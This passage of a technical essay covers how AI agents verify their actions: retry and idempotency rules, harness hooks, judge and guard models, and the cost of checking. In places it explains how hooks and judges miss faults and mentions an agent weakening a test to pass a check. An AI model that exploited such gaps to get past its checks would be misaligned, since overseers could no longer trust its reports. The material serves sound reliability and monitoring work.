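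Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, demonstrated the effect with payment software that restarts after a crash and processes recent orders again. A simulated payment provider deleted keys after 30 seconds. In six test cases, the software resent an order with the same key just after the 30 seconds had passed, and the provider charged the customer twice. When the provider kept the key long enough, it charged the customer only once.

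The longest possible time between the first attempt and the last retry must be shorter than the life of the key. This gap is easy to underestimate. In one of Sharma's examples, a 45-minute outage means that the software may process an order again 1.54 hours after the first attempt, mainly because it also has to work through the backlog. Stripe would still recognize the key then, but Chargebee would not. An agent that waits overnight for a person's approval can exceed much longer limits.

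### When to stop and ask a person

After an ambiguous reply to a write, the right next step depends mostly on what the service guarantees:

| What the agent knows | Next step |
|---|---|
| The original request carried a key that the service honours and still remembers | Send the identical request with the same key |
| The service reports that a request with this key is still running | Wait, then use the same key |
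| There is no key, but the service documents a maximum completion time | Wait for that time plus the visibility lag, read the state, and retry only if the effect is absent |
| The write only sets a value, such as an address | Repeat it, unless the late original could overwrite a newer value |
| There is no valid key and no known time limit, and the effect is absent | Ask a person or report the outcome as unknown |
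| The key has expired and the outcome is still unknown | Look for the effect, and do not retry with the old key or a new one |

The last row follows Stripe's advice to contact its support staff before repeating an operation whose outcome nobody can determine. A person at the service may be able to see whether the original request is still waiting, or cancel it, which the agent can't do by reading alone.

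Stopping instead of retrying works well when someone answers. In LIMBO, agents that never repeated a late write carried out the action exactly once in 99% of 84 episodes. But the agents tested did not stop more readily when the stakes were higher. After an ambiguous error, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

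Extra safeguards can also make an agent less likely to ask the operator. One of Li's wrappers included a message that it would check the state before allowing an identical retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a request still in flight. A more accurate message would have said that the outcome was unknown and that a read showing no change would not prove the request had failed.

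## Who runs the check: the agent, its harness or a separate judge

An agent can check its own work, its harness can run a fixed check automatically, or a second model can judge the work. Suppose an agent has to change an invoice function so that a shop charges tax on goods but not on shipping. It corrects standard orders but overlooks express orders, which the project's tests don't cover.

| Who checks | What triggers the check | What evidence it uses | How it fails |
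|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The model chooses to make another tool call | The conversation and anything its tools can read or run | It stops too early, or its test repeats its own mistake |
| The harness | An event, such as an edit or an attempt to finish | The output of a command that someone chose in advance | The command does not cover the fault, or does not run properly |
| A separate model | The harness or the agent calls it, usually near the end | The request, plus a diff, a record of the run or the live environment | It lacks context and raises false alarms, or lacks evidence and misses errors |

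In this example, the agent will find the mistake only if it tries an express order. A harness that runs the existing tests will report a pass. A second model that compares the diff with the request may flag the code for express orders, but may also flag an exception that the user and the agent had agreed on.

### How prompts change the agent's own checking

Shi (2026), who helped make the programming benchmark DeepSWE, said in a talk titled *DeepSWE* that one sentence in a prompt can discourage an agent from testing its work. The prompt template of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, states that the tests are already handled and that agents don't need to write new ones. Shi said that this discouraged even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from verifying their work during the task. DeepSWE's prompts contain no instruction to write tests or to skip them. With those prompts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus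 4.7 wrote tests in most runs, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often.

This observation comes from recorded runs, not a controlled experiment. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, and Shi named different models for each. A better test would run the same tasks with and without the sentence. The effect is still plausible, because the prompts in Chen and Peng's experiment also changed how much agents tested, though they barely changed how many issues the agents solved.

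OpenAI and Anthropic now recommend explicitly asking agents to check their work. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, which covers GPT-6.2, suggests telling the model to check that its work fully satisfies the request before it ends a turn, and to complete any remaining verification. For coding agents, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a guide to an earlier model, advises developers to state which tests they expect and what counts as acceptable work. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends giving the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite or a script that compares output with a known result. It also recommends asking for evidence, such as the command and its output, instead of a statement that the work succeeded.

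Asking an agent to run a specific check is probably more useful than giving it a general reminder. The agent designing a game console chip only repeated its faulty comparison when it got a general reminder. For the invoice function, "calculate the total for one standard and one express order, each with $10 of shipping" would expose the mistake, while "make sure that your work is correct" might not.

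### Checks that the harness runs

Anthropic describes instructions in a project's guidance file as advisory, and recommends hooks for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a command or other handler that the harness runs automatically at a set point. In Claude Code, two kinds are useful for checking effects:

- **PostToolUse** runs after a tool call succeeds. A developer might use it to run a code checker after every edit. It can send the agent an error message, but it cannot undo the edit.
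- **Stop** runs when the agent has finished responding. It can run the test suite and, if a test fails, send the agent back to work with the error message.

A Stop hook tests the work as it stands when the agent tries to finish, including any edits made since the agent's last check. This gives it an advantage over many checks that agents choose for themselves.

The trigger can still miss a change. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a PostToolUse hook set to run after the `Edit` and `Write` tools does not run when a shell command rewrites a file. A developer can instead run the hook after every successful tool call and have it look for changed files. Another event, FileChanged, fires when a named file changes, regardless of what changed it, but its hooks cannot block anything.

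A hook can also fail without stopping the agent. Claude Code treats exit code 2 as an instruction to block, but it usually continues after other non-zero codes. Many test runners return 1 when a test fails, so if a Stop hook runs one directly, the agent can finish despite the failed test. The hook needs a script that turns the failure into exit code 2. Claude Code also cancels a hook that reaches its time limit and discards its output. The `onFailure` setting can make some broken hooks block the action, but it has no effect on Stop hooks, because the agent can't repair a hook that won't run.

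Even a working Stop hook does not guarantee that the check passes, because Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn after eight consecutive continuations. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so by default the limit mainly stops an agent that keeps trying to finish without doing anything.

A passing hook shows only that the declared checks passed. If the tests omit express orders, the hook will not check them, and if the agent has weakened a test, the hook will run the weaker version. RUIBench's failure reports and retries were similarly limited because they covered only individual actions. Developers can also have the harness run tests automatically during training, but those runs can detect only what the tests check for.

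Some hooks call a model instead of a script. A prompt hook sends the developer's question and the hook's input to a model in one call. At the end of a turn, that input includes the agent's final message, so the model may be judging what the agent claims it did rather than the work itself. An agent hook starts a subagent that can read and search files for up to 50 turns. Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production use.

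### Judges that read a record of the run

A separate judge can examine a recording after the agent has finished. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one for web tasks, called the Universal Verifier. It works in four main steps:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the request alone, before it sees the run. This keeps the agent's behaviour from shaping the standard.
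2. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion and selects the best evidence for each.
3. It scores the criteria with and without the screenshots, which helps reveal claims that the images don't support.
4. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, and decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Rosset and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The first five rows cover the same 140 runs, and the last row covers 106 runs that outside annotators labelled.

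| Judge and model | Kappa | Failed runs accepted (missed errors) | Successful runs rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2, outside labels | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

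Giving the two older judges a stronger model mostly made them stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but also rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier did better with the same model, so its design accounts for much of the improvement.

The last row is the fairer estimate, because the developers refined the verifier on the first set. In the last row, a successful run was about nine times as likely to pass as a failed one (69% against 8%), compared with 2.3 times for the terminal agents' own checks. The tasks differ, so this comparison does not directly measure the benefit of a separate judge. The false alarms are a serious drawback while an agent is working, because a harness that sent the agent back after every rejection would reopen almost a third of the successful runs.

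Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Agreement among the outside annotators had a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57. When they saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure. Some had overlooked a real failure, but the verifier's reasoning might also have been persuasive enough to influence them.

### A judge that can inspect the environment

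A recording may not contain the deciding evidence, such as the contents of a saved file. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a judge access to the computer after the agent has finished. The judge writes a few criteria and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It can send the unresolved ones to a second model, the probe, which looks for evidence by opening menus and files. The judge can use the probe at most twice per run, for up to 15 steps each time.

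The judge has to choose a useful check and stop at the right time. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes proves failure. VeriCUA's trained judge directed the probe to look for such a slide, while GPT-5.4 had it compare every slide and never reached a verdict. In another case, the probe found a setting in two steps when the trained judge specified which menu contained it. Without that location, the probe took nine steps and failed.

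On desktop tasks, the trained judge agreed with the benchmark's own grader on 74.09% of verdicts without probing and 82.00% with up to two rounds of probing. GPT-5.4 reached 81.88% on these tasks without special training, so VeriCUA's advantage was clearer on phones and websites. VeriCUA also used the probe less.

Wang and colleagues also used the judge to score an agent during reinforcement learning, once before training the judge and once afterwards:

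| | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts for which the judge tried to use the probe | 5.70% | 4.28% |
| Failed probe requests | 16.6% | 3.2% |
| Successful runs rejected (false negatives) | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Agreement with the benchmark's grader | 77.8% | 81.4% |

The two judges scored different runs because each was helping to train its own copy of the agent. The trained judge's remaining errors were mostly failed runs that it accepted. It disagreed with the grader in 18.6% of verdicts. Wrongly rejected successes and unresolved verdicts account for at most 5 percentage points of that, so it accepted a failed run in at least 13% of all verdicts. The Universal Verifier had the opposite weakness of rejecting successful runs.

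The judge's rewards help explain why it rarely used the probe. A correct verdict earned 1.0 without probing and 0.7 with it, while a wrong one cost 0.7 without probing and 0.3 with it. Let p be the chance that the judge is right from the screenshots alone, and q the chance that it is right after probing. Leaving aside unresolved verdicts, which cost 1.0, the expected rewards are:

- Without probing: 1.0p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7
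- With probing: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

Probing earns the judge more only if q > 1.7p − 0.4, where p is its accuracy from the screenshots alone and q is its accuracy after probing. If the judge is right 70% of the time from the screenshots, probing has to raise that to more than 79%. If it is already right more than about 82% of the time, even a perfect probe would not earn it more. A developer who uses such a judge for costly or irreversible work might want a reward schedule that favours probing more.

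Inspection also risks changing the environment, which reading a recording does not. The probe's instructions forbid saving, editing or deleting anything, but its clicks still change the state of the interface. A database query or a copy of the environment would be safer where one is available.

### Judges that look for missing steps

Many guard models, which are judges that monitor agents for safety, look for forbidden actions. An agent can avoid all of these and still skip a necessary step, such as deleting an unencrypted copy of customer invoices after a repair. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these skipped steps unfulfilled obligations. They tested 14 existing models on 240 recorded runs, half of which were missing one to five necessary steps.

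Among the existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the most missing steps, 48.97%, and none produced an exactly correct list for more than 10% of the incomplete runs. Three existing guard models found at most 5.60%. ObligationGuard, a small model the researchers trained for this task, found 57.52% and got the whole list right in 21.67% of incomplete runs. It raised a false alarm on 10.83% of the complete runs, compared with 20.83% for Claude Opus 4.8.

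Steps that became necessary early in a run were harder to find. Across five of the existing models, the share of these steps found fell from 42.82% when at most four actions followed to 25.48% when more than sixteen followed. A judge that reads the record only at the end may therefore miss a temporary file created early in the run.

Feng and colleagues also compared several ways of intervening when an agent first tried to stop. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, attempted 186 programming tasks, and every method started from the same unfinished state. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

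| What the agent received | Solutions that worked and were secure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 (6.5%) |
| A list of missing steps from Qwen3-8B | 14 (7.5%) |
| A reminder to recheck for safety problems | 15 (8.1%) |
| A list from Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 (12.4%) |
| A list from ObligationGuard | 28 (15.1%) |

A separate judge helped substantially only if it was good at finding the missing steps. Qwen3-8B was also separate from the agent, but its lists did no better than the reminder. The better judges also gave the agent specific instructions, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from a second view and how much from naming the problem. ObligationGuard's advice also broke three working solutions and made one secure solution insecure. The results concern security, and the best two judges differed by only five tasks.

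### Independence, context and cost

A judge with a fresh context starts without the reasoning behind the work. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends using one for the final check, while the agent tests its own work throughout the task. But a judge given only a diff and a list of criteria has no record of what the user said earlier. If the user had agreed that one customer would pay tax on shipping, the judge might report that exception as a mistake.

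Giving the judge the whole conversation restores this context but also exposes the judge to the agent's unsupported claims. A better compromise is to give it the user's messages, the criteria and direct evidence from the environment, and leave out the agent's explanation of why the work is correct. The judge's instructions also affect its findings. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and recommends limiting findings to correctness and the stated requirements.

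A judge also adds model calls. For a run with 40 screenshots and five criteria, the Universal Verifier needs 200 relevance ratings before it can score the evidence. A command hook needs no model call, so it makes sense to use hooks for anything a script can test and reserve the judge for questions such as whether the agent missed part of the request. If the judge objects to the code for express orders, the agent can test the objection by calculating the total for one express order before it edits anything.

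## What checking costs and when it pays

A read-back adds more work than one extra tool call, because its result usually stays in the agent's context and the model has to process it again at every later step. The check is worth this work only if it is likely enough to find an error that the agent can still do something about.

### The costs of one check

A check adds five kinds of cost to a run:

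- **Generated tokens:** The model writes the tool call and often some reasoning before it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so 200 generated tokens cost as much as 1,000 tokens of input.
- **Returned tokens:** The model reads the result, which may be one line or a long log.
- **Context:** The result takes up space in every later prompt.
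- **Waiting time:** The user waits for the tool to run and for the model to respond to the result.
- **Service load:** Each read uses some of the service's capacity and counts toward the agent's request limit.

An easily overlooked cost of checking is that the harness resends the result, along with the rest of the conversation, in every later model call. If a read-back returns 1,500 tokens and the agent then makes 40 more calls, the result adds 1,500 × 40 = 60,000 input tokens. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which stores the processed beginning of a prompt for reuse. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the 60,000 tokens cost as much as 6,000 uncached ones. Adding the 1,500 tokens from the first reading brings the total to the equivalent of 7,500 tokens at full price.

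Anthropic charges a tenth as much for cached tokens as for new ones on most Claude models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.2, the same result costs as much as 3,000 new tokens. These totals exclude a 25% surcharge for storing text in the cache.

An agent can lose the caching discount during a slow check, because Anthropic's standard cache entries last only five minutes. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 has a context of 100,000 tokens and waits six minutes for a test suite. Its next call has to store the context again, which costs $1.00 instead of $0.02. A one-hour cache prevents this but costs more to write.

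Agents that work on a screen can lose time by looking too early or too late. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) measures the waste as idle time plus a fixed penalty for each step spent on a premature observation or an outdated action. An action is outdated if the screen changed while the model was reasoning. The proposed harness uses a continuous stream of screen images to determine when the agent should observe again and to cancel actions that no longer fit.

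### A log, a summary and a screenshot

The form of the evidence can matter more than the number of checks. The table below assumes 40 later calls and a cached price of one-tenth the uncached price for every provider, to keep the rows comparable.

| Observation | Tokens | Cost in new tokens, including 40 later calls |
|---|---|---|
| Test summary with the number of tests and the names of those that failed | About 100 | 500 |
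| Screenshot, 1920 × 1080 pixels, Gemini 4 | 2,240 | 11,200 |
| The same screenshot, GPT-6 Astra | 2,448 | 12,240 |
| The same screenshot, Claude 4.7 or later | 2,691 | 13,455 |
| Full test log of 100 kilobytes | About 25,000 | 125,000 |

The Claude figure comes from Anthropic's *Vision*. Google's *Media resolution* lists 2,240 tokens for the setting Google recommends for computer use, twice the default. OpenAI divides an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the number of squares by 1.2, so this screenshot takes 60 × 34 × 1.2 = 2,448 tokens. The size of the log is a rough estimate based on Anthropic's figure for web pages, and test output may contain more tokens per kilobyte.

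A full log therefore uses about as many tokens as nine or ten screenshots, or 250 summaries. The summary shows that three tests failed, but the agent may need the log to find out why. Shrinking a screenshot reduces the number of tokens it uses, but small text may become unreadable.

### When a check pays

A check pays for itself if its expected benefit is larger than its expected cost. This takes seven quantities:

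- p is the chance that the work is wrong.
- d is the chance that the check detects an error.
- r is the chance that the agent repairs an error it has detected.
- L is the loss that a repair avoids.
- c is the cost of the check.
- f is the chance that the check raises a false alarm on correct work.
- k is the cost of investigating a false alarm.

The agent avoids the loss only if the work is wrong, the check detects the error and the repair succeeds, so the expected benefit is p·d·r·L. It pays c every time. If the work is right, which has a chance of 1 − p, it also risks a false alarm that costs k. The check therefore pays when:

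p·d·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·k

Suppose p = 0.1, d = 0.6, r = 0.5 and f = 0.1. The last three are close to the average rates for the terminal agents. Suppose also that the check uses 7,500 tokens, as in the example above, and a false alarm uses 5,000. The left side is then 0.03L and the right side is 7,500 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 7,950, so L must exceed 265,000 tokens.

| Change to the example | L must exceed (tokens) |
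|---|---|
| None | 265,000 |
| Half of the work is wrong (p = 0.5) | 52,000 |
| Only 1% of the work is wrong (p = 0.01) | 2,665,000 |
| The check detects 90% of errors (d = 0.9) | 177,000 |
| The agent reads a 100-token summary (c = 500) | 32,000 |

At $4 per million tokens, 265,000 tokens cost $1.06. L includes the harm to the user as well as the tokens needed to redo the work, and a wrong order or a lost file often costs more than a dollar. But a check on a draft that the user will read anyway may not be worth the money.

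L should be the loss avoided minus the cost of the repair. The rule leaves out the value of detecting an error that the agent can't repair but can warn the user about. For a second check, d should include only the errors that the first one missed.

### Whether the result could change the next step

A check has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* Suppose a remembered address has a 20% chance of being wrong, and sending a parcel to the wrong address costs $100, so the expected loss is $20. A perfect check would reveal whether the address is wrong, but if the agent ships either way, the expected loss is still $20, plus the cost of the check. The agent gains only if it would hold the parcel back after a bad result.

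Wang and colleagues also show that the right decision depends on what is at stake as well as on how reliable the memory is. In an invented example, an address has a 10% chance of being out of date, declining to ship costs $10, and a check costs $0.50 and gives the right answer 95% of the time. The check confirms a wrong address in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of all cases and rejects the address, rightly or wrongly, in 14%. If a parcel sent to the wrong address costs θ dollars, the expected costs are:

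- Ship without checking: 0.1θ
- Check, and ship only if the check confirms the address: 0.50 + 0.14 × 10 + 0.005θ = 1.90 + 0.005θ
- Decline: 10

| Loss if the address is wrong (θ) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below $20 | Ship without checking |
| $20 to $1,620 | Check first |
| Above $1,620 | Decline without checking |

For losses above $1,620, the check is not reliable enough to make shipping worthwhile. A perfect check that cost less than $9 would be worth using however valuable the parcel. In practice, an agent facing a loss this large should look for a more reliable check, such as asking the customer.

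These checks test remembered facts before an action, but the same reasoning applies to read-backs. Reading a record after an update is useful if a bad result would lead the agent to repair the record, stop, or report something different to the user.

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-GUARD, a program that estimates how likely each remembered fact is to be wrong and how much harm acting on it would do if it were. It picks the check with the largest expected benefit, then reconsiders after each result. The table shows its results on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tasks such as sending messages and changing settings. The static policy received the same information but did not adapt to the results of its checks.

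| Policy | Average cost of checks | Cases with a harmful action | Cases in which an approved action ran | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 66.67% | 100% | 68.23% |
| Every available check | 1.976 | 23.67% | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| Static policy | 1.843 | 0% | 38.83% | 72.34% |
| AMV-GUARD | 1.219 | 0% | 44.17% | 73.91% |

AMV-GUARD spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy and 38.3% less than a policy that ran every check. When only the size of the possible loss varied, AMV-GUARD checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

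The 0% figure covers only harm from outdated facts. The total rises to 7.03% of runs with AMV-GUARD when it includes harm from mistakes in planning and in understanding the request. Acting without checks was harmful in two-thirds of the test cases, so the test contained far more outdated facts than an agent would normally encounter.

The results were weaker in AppWorld, where the team tested only the decision rule. Checking reduced harmful actions, but it also reduced task completion. Agents completed 35.5% of tasks with no checks, 30.5% with the static policy, 28.0% with AMV-GUARD, and 11.0% when they ran every check. AMV-GUARD's checks cost 21.3% less than the static policy's.

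### Agents that check when they don't need to

Models do not reliably skip checks that aren't worth their cost. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), seven models could pay to test an imperfect partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios, but six of the models often bought one anyway. A Gemini model did so in 26 of the 32 scenarios and a Claude Sonnet model in 29. Many of these tests could not have changed the decision, and others had some value but less than their cost. An unnecessary check can still be a small mistake. In one scenario, testing raised the expected total cost by only about 2.5%, from 10.009 to 10.262.

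*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often make another query after judging that it won't help. At each decision, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in that copy how useful its results were, and discarded the reply so it couldn't affect the run. They also compared how well the agents did when they continued with how well they did when they answered immediately. The agents used small models with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger models may be better at stopping.

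Agents may also repeat checks because they have nothing better to try. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave five models a search task with noisy measurements, and three of them re-measured known candidates too often. When these three received a tidier record of their measurements or an explanation of the search space, re-testing rose in half of the comparisons. Offering ten untested candidates reduced it in all three models. This suggests that an agent that keeps repeating checks may need a new option more than a reminder to check less.

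To find out whether an observation was worthwhile, researchers can run the agent from the same point with and without it. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) saves the environment's state, continues separately from each permitted action, and records the success, resources used and critical errors that follow. A single successful run doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded with fewer calls. *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that search images, and treats another look as justified only if its expected benefit outweighs the resources it requires.

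### Checking every step, at milestones or at the end

Agents need to check irreversible actions before taking them. Once a support agent has emailed the wrong customer, there is almost no way to undo the mistake, so checking the sent email can at best let the agent tell the user what went wrong. Checking the recipient and text before sending takes about the same effort and can prevent the error.

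Actions that later steps depend on are also worth checking early. If an agent picks the wrong customer record and builds 38 later steps on it, at 7,000 tokens each, the mistake wastes 266,000 tokens. That is just enough to justify the 7,500-token check in the main example, even without counting harm to the customer. The same mistake in the last step would waste very little work.

A simple model shows how the three schedules compare when the agent can redo its work. Suppose a task has 40 steps, at most one goes wrong, and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. A check takes as much work as one step and always finds the error, and the agent then redoes everything from the wrong step onward. The table shows all amounts of work in steps.

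| When the agent checks | Cost of the checks | Average work redone after an error | Total if 10% of runs have an error | Total if every run has an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 40 | 1 | 40.1 | 41 |
| After every 10 steps | 4 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Only at the end | 1 | 20.5 | 3.1 | 21.5 |

Checking at milestones takes the fewest steps overall when errors are common, while a single check at the end takes the fewest when they are rare. If a task has *N* steps, each check takes *a* steps, and the chance of an error during the run is *q*, the best interval between checks is about √(2*Na*/*q*). With *N* and *a* fixed, an interval of 28 steps when 10% of runs have an error drops to 9 when every run does. If checks take a tenth as many steps, for example because the harness runs them in code, the 9-step interval falls to about 3.

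Milestones should follow the structure of the task rather than a fixed count. A coding agent might test each component before building on it and check a migration script on a copy before running it on real data. It still needs to check the whole task at the end.

### What SWE-Verifier adds about timing

*SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of timing with a different kind of verification, which scores a coding agent's proposed commands before any of them runs. This can steer the agent away from a poor command, but it cannot show whether a command worked, because it does not check the environment afterwards.

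In a preliminary test on 500 programming issues, the model MiniMax-M2.7 proposed five actions at selected steps and then chose among them:

| Steps at which the model compared actions | Share of steps | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| While validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97× |
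| While finishing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |

Comparing actions at every step more than doubled the cost but barely increased the number of issues solved. The differences in issues solved could be due to chance, because each schedule had only one run. The last two costs exclude the cost of running the model that identified which phase the agent was in.

The finished system uses a small model to score each proposed action and asks for alternatives only if the score is low. It compared alternatives at 3.43% of steps. It solved 77.20% of issues, up from 75.47% without the system, at 1.09 times the baseline cost. Zou and colleagues count the small model as free because it runs locally, so the true cost is somewhat higher.

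Better choices can shorten a run, but rarely by enough to offset the cost of frequent comparisons. When MiniMax-M2.7 compared three actions at every step in the main experiment, its runs fell from 46.4 to 38.5 steps on average, but total cost rose to 3.35 times the baseline. Zou and colleagues estimate that verification at every step would have to shorten runs by 42% to 66% to break even, depending on whether the verifier's calls cost money. The largest reduction they observed was 19%.

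### Cost per run and cost per solved task

A method that uses more tokens per attempt can still use fewer per solved task if it succeeds more often. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* with an agent that keeps a stack of goals, with the overall task at the bottom and the current goal on top. When the agent takes up a goal, after a failure and after an important change in the environment, a model call checks whether the current goal still serves the task and whether the agent can pursue it yet. The agent doesn't run this check after every action.

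If something is missing, the agent adds it as a new goal. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to settle a restaurant bill, but the phone app rejected its request because the agent had not logged in. The check identified the missing login, and the agent logged in before continuing. After repeated failures, the agent can abandon a goal and return to the one below it. Abandoning a goal changes only the plan and does not undo anything the agent has done.

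Liu and colleagues used the small model Qwen3.5-9B to compare this method with ReAct, the standard loop of reasoning, acting and observing. ALFWorld contains household tasks described in text, and ScienceWorld contains simple science experiments. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the extra tokens per run divided by the increase in the success rate.

| Benchmark | Success rate | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task | Extra tokens per extra solved task |
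|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 17.26% → 35.71% | 138,900 → 221,500 | 804,800 → 620,200 | 448,000 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 8.63% → 30.70% | 223,300 → 448,500 | 2,587,500 → 1,460,900 | 1,020,000 |
| ALFWorld | 81.34% → 87.31% | 63,100 → 67,100 | 77,600 → 76,900 | 67,000 |
| ScienceWorld | 33.18% → 47.39% | 66,600 → 162,500 | 200,700 → 342,900 | 675,000 |

The method used more tokens per run on every benchmark. Per solved task, it used fewer tokens on AppWorld, about the same number on ALFWorld and 71% more on ScienceWorld. It could still be worthwhile on ScienceWorld if each extra success was worth more than 675,000 tokens.

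The costs cover diagnosing failures and summarizing earlier work as well as checking. They also come from a weak model with a lot of room to improve. With GPT-4o, the method raised success on the normal AppWorld tasks only from 48.81% to 50.00%, which might not justify the extra calls.

### Cutting the cost without losing the evidence

An agent can often get the same answer from a smaller result, but each way of shortening it may remove something important.

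| Method | What it may hide |
|---|---|
| Query only the fields that should have changed | Damage to other fields or records |
| Compare hashes instead of reading files | What changed and whether the new content is right |
| Keep only the failures from a log | Warnings, or a test run that stopped early |
| Remove old results from context | Evidence that the agent needs later |

A hash is a kind of checksum. A common type, SHA-256, is always 64 characters when written out, however large the file. Hashes are good for confirming that a copy matches the original, or that 200 files the agent did not mean to touch are unchanged. They are less useful for checking an edit, unless the agent can compute the hash of the intended file separately. They can raise false alarms, because a new timestamp inside a file changes the whole hash.

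For a test log, the harness can save the full output to a file and return the exit code, the number of tests that ran, the failure messages and the file's location. The agent can then search the log if it needs more detail.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, tested removing screenshots from the context of an agent that could click on the screen and call text-based tools. The agent kept its last two screenshots instead of the usual four, and the harness left out the screenshot after any successful tool call. This cut input from 337,100 to 219,500 tokens per task, but success fell from 34.5% to 30.6%. After retraining with the shorter history, the agent reached 37.8%, at 53% of the input cost of an agent with the longer history, which reached 33.0%. The earlier drop therefore seems to have come largely from the unfamiliar format rather than from missing evidence.

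Leaving out screenshots after successful calls is still risky, because "successful" means only that the tool returned no error. Fan and colleagues give the example of a find-and-replace command that reports success after making zero replacements. The omitted screenshot would have been the only visual evidence of the failure. It would be safer to omit the screenshot only when the text result confirms the effect, for instance by including the number of replacements.

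Starting with a check that needs little compute can also reduce the number of checks that need more. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied systems that generate 16 attempts at a programming issue and select the best. For one agent, selection took about 1,050,000 tokens per issue, compared with 850,000 for generating the attempts. Their filter discards half of the attempts before selection, using internal signals the model has already computed. This cut selection tokens by 49% to 62% with little change in the share of issues solved.

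A fast check has to suit the question. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a check in code takes microseconds, while a model judge takes seconds. But code may silently miss violations if a developer uses it for a question that requires judgment. For example, a script can confirm that a financial disclosure mentions a conflict of interest, but not that the conflict is significant.

Removing old results can even raise the cost, because the provider can reuse a cached prompt only up to the first change. Suppose an agent on Claude Fable 5.2 deletes a 25,000-token log that has 100,000 tokens of later conversation after it. The provider has to cache those 100,000 tokens again, which costs about $0.98 more than reading them from the cache. The deletion saves half a cent per call, so it pays for itself only after about 200 more calls. Shortening the log before the model first reads it avoids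 this cost.

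## How outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the habit

Training partly determines how often a model checks the effects of its actions. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the finished task passes its grader. The agent gets no reward for the check itself, so checking becomes more common only if attempts that include a check pass more often than attempts that don't. Researchers have recorded both increases and decreases in checking.

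### How a check gets credit

In group-relative training, the model makes several attempts at the same task, the grader gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the software compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a system that trains coding agents inside existing harnesses in this way, with eight attempts per task. The advantage of attempt *i* is:

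Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + 0.000001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose three of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.29 and each failing one −0.77. Suppose also that the agent ran a test after its last edit in four of the attempts:

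| Attempts | Passed | Failed | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with a final test | 2 | 2 | +1.0 |
| Four without one | 1 | 3 | −1.0 |

On balance, this group makes a final test more likely. In general, if *n* attempts contain a check and *m* do not, the advantages of the checked attempts add up to:

(nm / (n + m)) × (pass rate with a check − pass rate without one) / standard deviation

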